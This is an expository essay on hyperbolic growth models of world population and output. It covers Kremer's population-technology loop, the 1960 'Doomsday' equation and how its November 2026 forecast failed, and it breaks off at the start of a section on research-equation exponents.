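# Can a single feedback mechanism explain the long-run growth of population and output?

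## The growth record and the arithmetic of acceleration

World population and output have grown, with interruptions, since people took up farming some 12,000 years ago, and for most of that time their growth rates rose too. Population grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year around 10,000 BC and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth in gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, sped up in much the same way. Economists, demographers and physicists have tried to explain this acceleration with a single feedback mechanism. The best-known version is a loop between population and technology, in which more people come up with more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population comes up with ideas faster still.

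Anyone who holds that this loop explains the long run is making three claims:

1. Growth followed one accelerating curve from the early days of farming until the twentieth century.
2. One mechanism produced that curve.
3. The mechanism makes separate historical causes unnecessary, so that the Industrial Revolution, for instance, needs no explanation of its own.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the next. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) investigates what it calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which concerns the shape of the curve and leaves its cause open. Even if that hypothesis is right, several unrelated causes that happened to overlap could have produced the curve. And even if the population–technology loop is real and caused most of the growth, coal deposits or political institutions might still have determined whether industry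 arrived in 1800 or a thousand years later.

### The record

Much of the economic literature starts from the figures in Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined earlier scholars' estimates into one series running from one million BC to 1990. A few rows show the overall pattern. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next estimate in the series.

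| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |

The early figures are educated guesses, reliable for orders of magnitude but not for anything finer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. The World Bank's series, republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis as FRED's *Population, Total for World*, had already reached 8.2 billion in mid-2025, up 0.9% from the year before. So the growth rate is now less than half what it was in the 1960s, and the acceleration has ended.

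Doubling times illustrate the earlier speed-up. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the population took nearly seven centuries to double from 0.25 to 0.5 billion, which it reached in the middle of the sixteenth century. It grew from 2.5 to 5 billion in the 37 years after 1950.

The rise was far from smooth. In Kremer's series the population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, when there were 50 to 100 million people. In the first two centuries AD, when there were 170 million or more, it grew by only 0.056% a year, and between 200 and 400 it did not grow at all. Growth was zero again in the thirteenth century, negative in the fourteenth, and zero between 1600 and 1650. A single accelerating curve therefore smooths over many centuries of stagnation, and the argument is partly about how much smoothing is justified.

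### Why output moved with population

Before about 1800, output and population rose together. The standard explanation, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that gains in output led to more people, so income per person stayed near a constant level. Economists call these conditions the Malthusian regime.

Kremer's model shows how this works. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. With the land set to one, output is Y = A·p^α, where α lies between zero and one, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). Kremer assumes that population rises whenever income per person is above some fixed level ȳ and falls whenever it is below. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, at

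p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If technology doubles, everyone at first produces twice as much, and the population starts to grow. As it grows, land per person shrinks and income falls back. If land's share of output, 1−α, is one third (Kremer thought that a generous estimate), income returns to its old level only when the population has multiplied by eight. Output has then also multiplied by eight, so a curve that fits population in this era will also fit output.

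The data agree, but they are less independent than one would like. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared the available series and found income per person mostly flat until about 1800, with a sharp upturn afterwards. But the economist Bradford De Long estimated world output back to one million BC by taking Kremer's population figures and projecting backwards a relationship between population and income from the period after 1820. Angus Maddison, the other main source, assumed near-subsistence income everywhere before 1500. Early output figures are therefore largely derived from population figures.

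After 1800, income per person rose as output grew faster than population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Population rose by less than a third over the same period. The earliest doublings of gross world product perhaps took millennia.

### The growth law

Write N for the size of whatever is growing, people or output, and t for time in years. The simplest law that ties the growth rate to size is

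dN/dt = a·N^(1+β).

Dividing both sides by N gives a percentage growth rate of a·N^β. The constant a scales the rate, and the growth exponent β measures how strongly the rate responds to size. If β = 0, the rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If β is above zero, the rate rises with N and each doubling takes less time than the last, which is hyperbolic growth. At β = 1, the simple hyperbola, doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

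To solve the equation for β above zero, collect the N terms on one side and integrate from a starting size N₀ at date t₀. The result is

N₀^(−β) − N^(−β) = β·a·(t − t₀),

and solving for N gives

N(t) = [N₀^(−β) − β·a·(t − t₀)]^(−1/β).

The expression in square brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. Because N is that expression raised to a negative power, N becomes infinite when the brackets reach zero, and they do so at a definite date:

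t∗ = t₀ + 1/(β·a·N₀^β).

This date is the finite-time singularity. Since a·N₀^β is the initial growth rate, the time from the start to the singularity is 1/(β × the initial growth rate).

Suppose β = 1 and the population's annual growth rate is 0.5% for every billion people, close to the 0.52% that Kremer estimated from his full series. Starting from one billion, the first doubling takes 100 years. At two billion the growth rate is 1%, so the next doubling takes 50 years, and the one after that takes 25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 + 50 + 25 + ... = 200 years. The formula gives the same answer, 1/(1 × 0.005) = 200. A population that grew at a fixed 0.5% would double every 139 years.

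| Starting from 1 billion and 0.5% a year | Exponential (β = 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 139 years | 117 years | 100 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 139 years | 83 years | 50 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 139 years | 59 years | 25 years |
| Infinity | never | after 400 years | after 200 years |

Halving the exponent to β = 0.5 delays the singularity but does not prevent it. Each doubling then takes about 71% as long as the previous one, and the doubling times sum to 400 years. At β = 0.1 they would sum to 2,000 years. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, make the general point that any positive power of population in the growth rate, however small, produces a singularity.

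Not every accelerating curve reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a narrow band of growth laws between the exponential and the power law. Under one of them, dN/dt = N·log N, the growth rate rises without limit and N eventually overtakes every exponential, yet N stays finite at every date. The doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no upper bound, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Acceleration alone therefore does not establish a singularity; one has to show that the growth rate rises as some power of size.

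### What a singularity in the equation means

No population becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before t∗. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealizations that, in nature, signal a coming change of regime, much as the formulas for a phase transition give infinite values at the point where water boils. On that reading, t∗ is somewhat useful as a warning that the growth pattern cannot last, but not as a prediction of when population will become infinite.

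The infinity also comes partly from treating time as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that a discrete-time version of its model never diverges. If the population in the worked example changes once every 25 years, about a generation, and grows by 12.5% per billion people each time, it is 5.4 billion after 200 years rather than infinite. After 300 years it is more than 500 billion. Discrete steps remove the infinity but not the explosive growth, which is what conflicts with a finite planet.

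### The size of the exponent

Kremer's estimates in the table give a crude first measurement of β. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose by a factor of about 755 and its growth rate by a factor of about 450. A power law relating the two changes requires a β of about 0.92, close to the value of 1 that gives a simple hyperbola. This calculation uses only the two endpoints, and the growth rate for 10,000 BC is based on very little evidence.

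Estimates of β from output data are lower. In AI Impacts' analysis of De Long's series, *Historical economic growth trends*, a doubling of the world economy multiplies absolute yearly growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, so β is between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman's preferred estimate, from a more elaborate statistical model, is 0.55. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from AD 1 to 1973 with a squared hyperbola, a constant divided by (t∗ − t)², which is the solution above with β = 0.5.

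Output can have a lower exponent than population and still grow faster. If population follows 1/(t∗ − t) and output follows the square of that, output grows at twice the rate of population at every moment, and income per person rises in proportion to population. This describes the last two centuries reasonably well. It describes earlier centuries poorly, because population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1800 while income per person stayed roughly flat. A single exponent for the whole output series therefore averages over two rather different periods.

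The singularity formula offers another check, since a law that held exactly would give the same t∗ from any starting date. AI Impacts found that growth between about AD 1 and 500 implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century. The squared hyperbola reaches infinity in July 2005. It is remarkable that these dates agree to within a few centuries, given the data and how early some of the starting points are, but the agreement is much looser than the formula's exact date suggests.

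### The straight line in 1/N

For β = 1 there is a simple visual test. Put β = 1 into the solution and it becomes

1/N = 1/N₀ − a·(t − t₀).

Under simple hyperbolic growth, the reciprocal of population, 1/N, falls in a straight line over time with slope −a and reaches zero at the singularity. In the worked example, 1/N starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 every year, so it is 0.5 after 100 years, 0.25 after 150 and 0 after 200. Land per person is proportional to 1/N, so it shrinks by the same number of square meters every year until nothing remains. Under exponential growth, land per person shrinks by a fixed percentage every year and never reaches zero, and the graph of the logarithm of N against time is a straight line instead.

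The test is useful because a hyperbola on an ordinary graph looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden takeoff, so people look for an event that explains the bend. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plotted the reciprocals and found no bend at the Industrial Revolution. But he found three lines rather than one, covering 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200 and AD 1400 to 1950, with disturbed periods between them. The value of *a* was about 2.2% a year per billion people on the earliest line, 0.34% on the medieval one and 0.45% on the modern one. A more than sixfold drop in a supposed constant is hard to dismiss, even if each stretch is close to straight.

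Different mechanisms can produce the same line, so Nielsen is wrong to infer an unchanged mechanism from an unchanged line. Kremer gives an example in which technology growth depends only on existing technology and accelerates regardless of the number of people, while population follows technology in the Malthusian way. With a suitable exponent, population growth is again proportional to population, and 1/N again falls in a straight line. To reject this rival model, Kremer had to look beyond the population curve. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so under the rival model its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

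## 1960: the first formula, and what became of its forecast

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, first drew wide attention to the hyperbola in world population and proposed a mechanism for it. Its authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois under Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They attributed the curve to communication between people.

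### From competition to coalition

Von Foerster and colleagues began with the ordinary equation for a population, dN/dt = a·N, where a, which they called the productivity, is births per person per year minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as numbers rise, because crowded organisms compete: what one fly eats is lost to the others. The simplest version is a = a₀ − a₁·N, which makes growth slow to a stop as N approaches a₀/a₁. This gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. A larger population does make it easier to find a mate, but von Foerster and colleagues thought that competition more than cancels this advantage.

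Organisms that communicate can instead form coalitions, and if these grow large enough, one can treat the whole population as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile, cope with more hazards and live better, in which case productivity rises with N. The authors cited the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the mass media as signs that people had formed such a coalition. They did not measure the coalition's strength at any date, and their equations have no variable for it.

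The mathematician Sarah Hart retold the argument in *News just in* (2026), in the week of the predicted doomsday, explaining that people differ from bacteria because they can think. Her version is close to Kremer's, in which people contribute ideas. The original 1960 article is vaguer. It says that people had always found the technology to feed themselves, or else had always produced enough people to master their technological tasks. Technology responds to population in the first case and population responds to technology in the second, and the article leaves both possibilities open.

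### Deriving the formula

To turn the coalition into an equation, the authors let productivity rise as a power of population:

a = a₀·N^(1/k).

Substituting this into dN/dt = a·N gives dN/dt = a₀·N^(1+1/k), which is the general growth law with an exponent β of 1/k. For a population of N₁ at date t₁, the singularity (t∗ above, t₀ in the article) therefore falls at

t₀ = t₁ + (k/a₀)·N₁^(−1/k).

Counting time backwards from t₀ simplifies the solution to N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)·(t₀ − t), so that

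N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

Three numbers, t₀, K and k, therefore fix the whole curve.

The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t). With k close to 1, population grows by 2% a year when fifty years are left and by 10% when ten are left. The doubling time is a fixed share of the time remaining, because N doubles whenever t₀ − t shrinks by the factor 2^(−1/k). For k = 0.99 that factor is 0.4965, so each doubling takes just over half of the time left. (The article gives the share as 0.445, which does not follow from its equation and looks like an arithmetic slip.) In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would have taken about 34 years. Shendruk (2026) noted in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it would have taken five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

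### The fit to 24 estimates

Von Foerster and colleagues collected estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded those that seemed to be copies of one another, and kept 24, several of them from encyclopedias and almanacs. They fitted the curve by least squares, leaving out the 1958 figure.

| Constant | Fitted value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 ± 5.50 | date of the singularity |
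| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ | scale of the population |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 | inverse of the growth exponent β |

The typical gap between curve and data (the root mean square deviation) was about 7%.

A k of 0.990 means a β of 1.01, which is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. Each doubling of the population doubled its growth rate, a stronger effect than the authors had expected when they introduced productivity as a "weak function" of population. In a classroom exercise based on the article, Smith and Moore ask students whether the exponent did turn out to be small. The coalition argument implies that productivity should rise with population, but it gives no reason for a one-to-one relationship.

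The argument also requires a different N. A coalition can include only people who are in contact, directly or through others, and in AD 1 the inhabitants of the Americas, Australia and Eurasia were not in contact with one another. The 1960 paper uses world totals because they smooth out migration and local fluctuations. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but for most of the period those totals do not measure the size of any actual coalition.

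The exact day was chosen for effect. The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, and rounding to two places leaves a window of about four days, which includes Friday the thirteenth, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, called the date a joke in an interview with *Newsweek*. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, also quotes him on the error bound of five and a half years either way.

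Even that bound is too narrow, because it leaves out the possibility that the law stops holding. It measures only how far the scatter of the 24 points could shift the date if the law is right. The paper expressed confidence that the law would hold, calculating that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own error at about ten years, since the forecast extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation.

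Measuring this extrapolation as 4% of the calendar years since AD 1 is misleading. According to the formula, population doubled about five times between AD 1 and 1960, the period the data covered, and would have had to double infinitely many times in the next 67 years.

### The formula against the count

We can now compare the formula with later figures, and with earlier ones that its authors did not use. In the table below, the figures up to 1990 are Kremer's. The 1994 figure comes from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994), and the 1997 figure from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The last two rows use the World Bank's series.

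| Date | Formula | Estimate or count |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 16 million | 4 million |
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 830 million | 900 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 1997 | 6.2 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Mid-2025 | 130 billion | 8.2 billion |

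The formula fits the early rows poorly. Kremer's population grows more than fortyfold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, while the formula's grows about sixfold. The 7% deviation therefore describes the fit to the 24 estimates the authors chose, and another scholar's estimate for AD 1 is nearly twice what the formula gives. The authors also ran the curve backwards for amusement and got 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They attributed such absurd results to the assumption of communication, which loses its meaning in the distant past.

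The formula owes its reputation to the rows from 1960 to 1994. Shendruk judged it right until the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. This is correct for population totals, but growth rates did not follow the formula. It has population growing by 1.5% a year in 1960, passing 2% in 1977 and reaching 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was already about 2% in the 1960s, and it then declined. The world's population therefore grew faster than the formula required for some fifteen years and moved ahead of it, then grew more slowly until the totals crossed in about 1994. The acceleration that defines the formula had stopped a quarter of a century before that.

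Exponential growth at 2% a year from three billion people in 1960 gives 5.4 billion in 1990 and 6.6 billion in 2000, both closer to the actual count than the formula's forecasts. The formula's accuracy in the thirty years after publication is therefore hardly evidence for hyperbolic growth, since growth at a constant rate fits those years too.

### The letters in *Science*, and population "ahead of schedule"

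The article drew replies at once. The letters, including *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), and the authors' answer filled eleven pages of the 24 March issue of *Science*. One letter the journal planned to print was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that he took it for an attack, wrote a withering rebuttal, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned the truth. In June the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale published a letter titled "Population Density and Growth", and the authors' response ran to about five pages.

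The dispute was partly about what causes population growth. Demographers project population from fertility and mortality, with a separate assumption about how each will change. Von Foerster and colleagues used only total population, and argued that people's ability to communicate increases the resources available to them. Demographers would expect growth to slow as birth rates fell, but the formula has no birth rate that could fall independently of population, so the growth it predicts can only accelerate.

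The dispute was also about what kind of statement the 1960 article had made. Von Foerster and colleagues returned to the subject in April 1962 with a piece titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection usually works out what follows if certain rates or patterns continue, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 article's subtitle is a projection, because it says population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. But von Foerster and colleagues also wrote in the article that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Those are forecasts, and the condition in the subtitle does not cover them.

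For a long time, population counts seemed to support the formula. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups in *Science*. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was still ahead of schedule. The totals were indeed ahead in both years. The formula gives 3.6 billion for 1975, when there were about four billion people, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were five billion. But by 1987 it also implied growth of 2.5% a year, a rate that world population has never reached. *Binary Population Growth Processes*, by the physicist Richard Fowler (1983), offered a theory of the simple hyperbola in which yearly growth depends on the square of population, which is the same as setting β to 1. In 1990 Umpleby titled a paper on the dispute "The Scientific Revolution in Demography".

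The demographers' method soon gave a more accurate forecast. In the mid-1970s the United Nations' medium projection for the year 2000 was 6.25 billion, within about 3% of the actual figure, while the formula's forecast was 13% too high.

### The date arrives

In the weeks before 13 November 2026, most journalists and scholars who looked back at the forecast treated it as a plain error. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called it dead wrong, with about 8.3 billion people alive and many countries now worried about too few births. Even if the singularity is moved to the late end of the error bound, in mid-2032, and K and k stay the same, the formula still gives 27 billion people in mid-2025.

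The economist Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", published in *Science*, credited the 1960 model with innovation and early successes and discussed its eventual failure. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, objected that Birchenall had taken a joke too seriously. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalled from their discussions that von Foerster had meant the paper as a tongue-in-cheek way of showing that a stationary model was hopeless and that people should act on population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha thought the larger lesson was that one cannot predict a self-regulating system by extrapolating from its past.

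Rocha is surely right about the date. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people. The article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level. At the time this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and its suggestions included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. MacEachern finds it hard to tell whether the authors had birth control or coercion in mind. MacEachern also found that von Foerster replied to a Nova Scotia woman who had described the misery of forced motherhood, promising to use what influence he had on behalf of women's right to choose.

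The lesson about extrapolation is harder to find in the article. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology would keep up with population because it had done so for a hundred generations, and they expected population growth to keep accelerating unless people deliberately stopped it. The acceleration ended without the "peoplo-stat," the control mechanism they had proposed. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk points out. That is about the cut they asked for, though no one set a worldwide target. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

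### Which part of the mechanism failed

The 1960 law combines two steps in one equation. A larger population raises living standards, because the coalition is stronger, and higher living standards raise population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues linked the steps by writing that productivity, meaning births minus deaths, "reflects in a sense the living standard". This was a fair approximation for most of history, because in the Malthusian regime gains in output led to population growth.

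The forecast's failure shows that at least one of these steps stopped working after the 1960s, and the evidence suggests it was the step from living standards to births. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Living standards kept rising while population growth slowed. If larger populations do produce better technology, they could have kept doing so throughout.

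But the fit cannot show that they ever did, because Kremer's rival model, in which technology improves by itself, would match the 24 estimates just as well. Von Foerster and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart because they had no measure of technology separate from population and did not compare isolated populations of different sizes.

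## 1965 to 1993: people make ideas and ideas feed people

In the three decades after the 1960 article, economists and demographers worked out separately how technology affects population and how population affects technology, then combined the two into the population–technology loop. Most later writers discuss Michael Kremer's 1993 version of it.

### From Malthus to Lee

In the Malthusian half of the loop, which runs from technology to people, population growth brings income back to its old level after each invention. That level is not a biological minimum. *The Malthusian Trap* points out that Malthus noted it varied widely between times and places, and late marriage in north-western Europe is the best-known example. A higher level means that a given technology supports fewer people. In Kremer's formula, with land's share of output at one third, a society whose resting income ȳ is 10% higher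 has a population about 25% smaller.

Population is purely an effect in this scheme, but the Danish economist Ester Boserup treated it as a cause. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), she argued that improvements in farming arise within farming communities and are unlikely unless a growing population presses on them. When a village has too many people to feed with its present methods, it turns to more productive ones. *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture* (2011) compares the two causal chains. Technology plays no role in the simplest Malthusian chain, whereas population is the driving factor in Boserup's work.

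The two theories fit together because Malthus described how population responds to technology and Boserup described how technology responds to population. *On Induced Economic Change In Precapitalist Societies* (1982) combined them in a growth model where people respond to diminishing returns by changing both how hard they work and the size of their population. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined them in a model where population growth accelerates, because better methods allow more people, and the resulting crowding on the land forces further improvements in methods. Lee thought the model suited a first stage of growth, when technology could still overcome the limits of natural resources.

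Kremer kept Lee's structure but rejected Boserup's half of it. He argued that if hardship drives people to innovate, rising income should have made them try less. But over most of history, income and the rate of technological change rose together.

The objection is strongest after 1800, when income rose manyfold and technology improved faster than ever before. It is much weaker for earlier millennia, because the available series show little rise in income before 1800 and their compilers partly assumed that there was none. Boserup was also writing about farmers adopting new methods. Crowding could well have pushed them to do so, but that would not explain who invented the methods.

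### More people, more inventors

For the other half of the loop, in which people make ideas, Kremer drew on an argument about population size. In *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, Kuznets (1960) supposed for illustration that 0.05% of any population are geniuses and that another 10% are distinctly better than average at finding new facts and inventions. Doubling the population then doubles the number of both. Kuznets also expected each of them to achieve more, because a larger group covers more fields and discoveries in one field help others, as chemistry helps physics, and because large cities allow closer contact and more specialisation.

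Kuznets called the argument "clearly venturesome" and said the additional people must receive as much education and equipment as those already there, or their talent would be wasted. He thought rich countries could meet this condition but conceded that poor ones might not, since a family with ten children can rarely spend as much on each as a family with two. Nearly everyone in Kremer's million-year series was poor by that standard, so applying the argument to them also requires assuming that useful inventions did not need much schooling.

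In *The Ultimate Resource*, the economist Julian Simon treated people's capacity for new ideas as the key factor in economic growth. In the chapter *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, his examples of inventors include a taxi dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten cabs and a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. Simon traces the idea that larger populations are more likely to contain inventive people back to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one is more likely to find an "ingenious curious man" among four million people than among 400.

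China and India had the most people but did not lead the Industrial Revolution, which is a difficulty for the idea that more people produce more innovation. Simon answered with David Hume's argument that a single vast empire could stop improvements everywhere at once, while Europe's many neighbouring states limited each other's power. On this view, innovation depends on people's freedom to use their minds as well as on how many people there are. Simon also thought that scarcity raises prices and so rewards innovation. This is close to Boserup's mechanism, and it could operate alongside the effect of having more minds.

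Population size matters largely because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A village that doubles in size needs twice as many ploughs, but a better plough design has to be worked out only once. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, distinguishes ideas from nearly all other goods by their nonrivalry and derives increasing returns to scale from this property. Doubling land, labour and tools doubles output with the same ideas, so if the stock of ideas also grows, output more than doubles.

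In 1990 the economist Paul Romer incorporated the fact that ideas are not used up into growth theory. He shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work on technological innovation and growth (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*). If ideas were used up like ploughs, a population twice as large would have twice as many ideas but would also need twice as many. Technology would then improve at a rate that did not depend on population, and the feedback loop would not accelerate.

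### Kremer's simple model

Kremer combined the two halves in a few lines of algebra. The Malthusian half is the one already set out: with land fixed, output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology and p is population, and population settles where income per person equals ȳ, at

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

To turn this into a statement about growth, take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to time. Because ȳ is constant it drops out, leaving

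(dp/dt)/p = [1/(1−α)]·(dA/dt)/A.

When land's share, 1−α, is one third, population grows three times as fast as technology, because a 1% improvement in technology lets the land support about 3% more people.

The next line is the research equation, the formula for how fast technology improves. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that each invention raises A by a given percentage. Then

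(dA/dt)/A = g·p,

where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous line gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p.

This is the simple hyperbola, with a growth exponent β of 1, and the constant a of the general growth law is now g/(1−α). In the earlier worked example, population growth was 0.5% a year for every billion people, which makes g about 0.17%. A billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year, which allows their number to grow by 0.5%. The first doubling takes 100 years, during which technology improves by 26%. The second doubling requires another 26% improvement, but twice as many people are working on it at each stage, so it takes 50 years.

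### What the assumptions do

Fixed land ties population to technology. If land were unlimited, α would be 1 and income per person would equal A regardless of population. Population growth would then never bring income back to ȳ, and people would multiply at whatever rate biology allowed. If population did not respond to income, p would stay constant and technology would grow exponentially at the rate g·p.

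Growth accelerates because ideas depend on people. If technology improved by a constant percentage a year regardless of population, population would grow exponentially, at three times that percentage. If technology did not improve at all (g = 0), population would rise to the ceiling set by the land and stay there.

The model also requires that ideas spread, but Kremer pointed out that the equation allows a delay of any length. Larger countries therefore need not be richer or more inventive. Belgium, in his example, had fewer people than Zaire but could draw on inventions from all over the world and had the skills and institutions to use them. A region's own population should determine its progress only where contact with other regions was impossible, a prediction Kremer went on to test.

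Finally, the model assumes that g stays the same for a million years. Collins (2011), in *More people, more ideas*, objects that human ancestors reached modern brain size only in the last 100,000 years or so. Part of the acceleration in Kremer's series could therefore come from greater inventiveness instead of a larger population. The objection hardly applies to the 12,000 years since farming began, unless inventiveness kept evolving.

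Collins describes a model of that kind in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. In it, population growth speeds up both because there are more people and because each has more ideas. The model does not easily explain why natural selection would favour inventors, because others can copy a useful invention, and then its inventor has no more surviving children than they do. In the first version of the model, Collins and colleagues set the problem aside, suggesting that inventors might gain from prestige.

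### The general research equation

The simple model fails on recent data. Kremer's series has world population doubling between 1950 and 1990, so the growth rate of technology should have doubled as well. It stayed roughly constant or fell. Kremer allowed that measurement problems or temporary circumstances might explain this, but he also adopted a more flexible research equation, which builds on one that Jones had proposed in 1992:

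dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ.

The exponent ψ measures how total research output responds to the number of people. If ψ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as many improvements. Duplicated effort pushes ψ below 1, while the closer contact and specialisation that Kuznets described push it above 1.

The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is 1, each discovery raises technology by the same percentage, as in the simple model. If φ is 0, each discovery adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, even the absolute additions get smaller. Simon mentions both effects that φ combines in his chapter: people 10,000 years ago had little knowledge to build on, but all the easy discoveries were still ahead of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses an equivalent equation, calls the loss of easy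 discoveries "fishing out".

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) likewise allows the effect of past knowledge to be positive or negative. It separates the direct effect from an indirect one, in which better technology raises output, which funds more research. Estimates of φ can differ simply because some include the indirect effect and others hold research spending fixed.

With a constant population, φ alone determines how technology grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that technology grows exponentially if φ is 1, with the square of time if φ is 1/2, and linearly if φ is 0. Jones argued that φ is below 1, in which case a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth. This does not rule out hyperbolic growth when the population is also growing.

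It does not, because population responds. Divide the research equation by A to get technology's growth rate, g·p^ψ·A^(φ−1), and insert it into the Malthusian growth equation. The settled population implies A = ȳ·p^(1−α), so A can be replaced by a power of p. The result is

(dp/dt)/p = [g·ȳ^(φ−1)/(1−α)]·p^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)).

The growth exponent is therefore

β = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ).

The first term is the contribution of additional people, and the second is the drag from harder discovery. Land's share scales down the drag because population rises much faster than technology. When α = 2/3, a doubling of technology leaves eight times as many people looking for the next improvement. The table gives β for several research equations at this value of α.

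| Assumption about research | ψ | φ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each invention adds a constant absolute amount | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Research takes a fixed share of output | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Kremer's calibrated values | 6/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Technology improves without people | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With ψ at 1, the loop stops accelerating only when φ falls to −2. At that value, each doubling of technology means the same number of people add only a quarter as much to it in absolute terms. The conclusion that population growth accelerates therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about research, as long as extra output still becomes extra people.

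Kremer also let research productivity depend on income, with g = k·y^δ. This matters when population changes suddenly. If immigration doubles the population while technology stays the same, and δ is 1, income per person falls by about 21%, each person invents less, and total research output rises by 59% instead of 100%. Research output would fall only if δ exceeded 3, that is, if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run, δ does not affect β, because income stays near ȳ while population grows. So poor, crowded countries can have little invention per head even if the loop is operating worldwide.

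In this variant, replacing income by A·p^(α−1) in the simple research equation makes φ equal to 1 + δ, which is above 1. Kremer's argument against values above 1, set out below, means that income can help research only if the direct effect of existing technology is weaker by at least δ.

### Choosing φ and ψ

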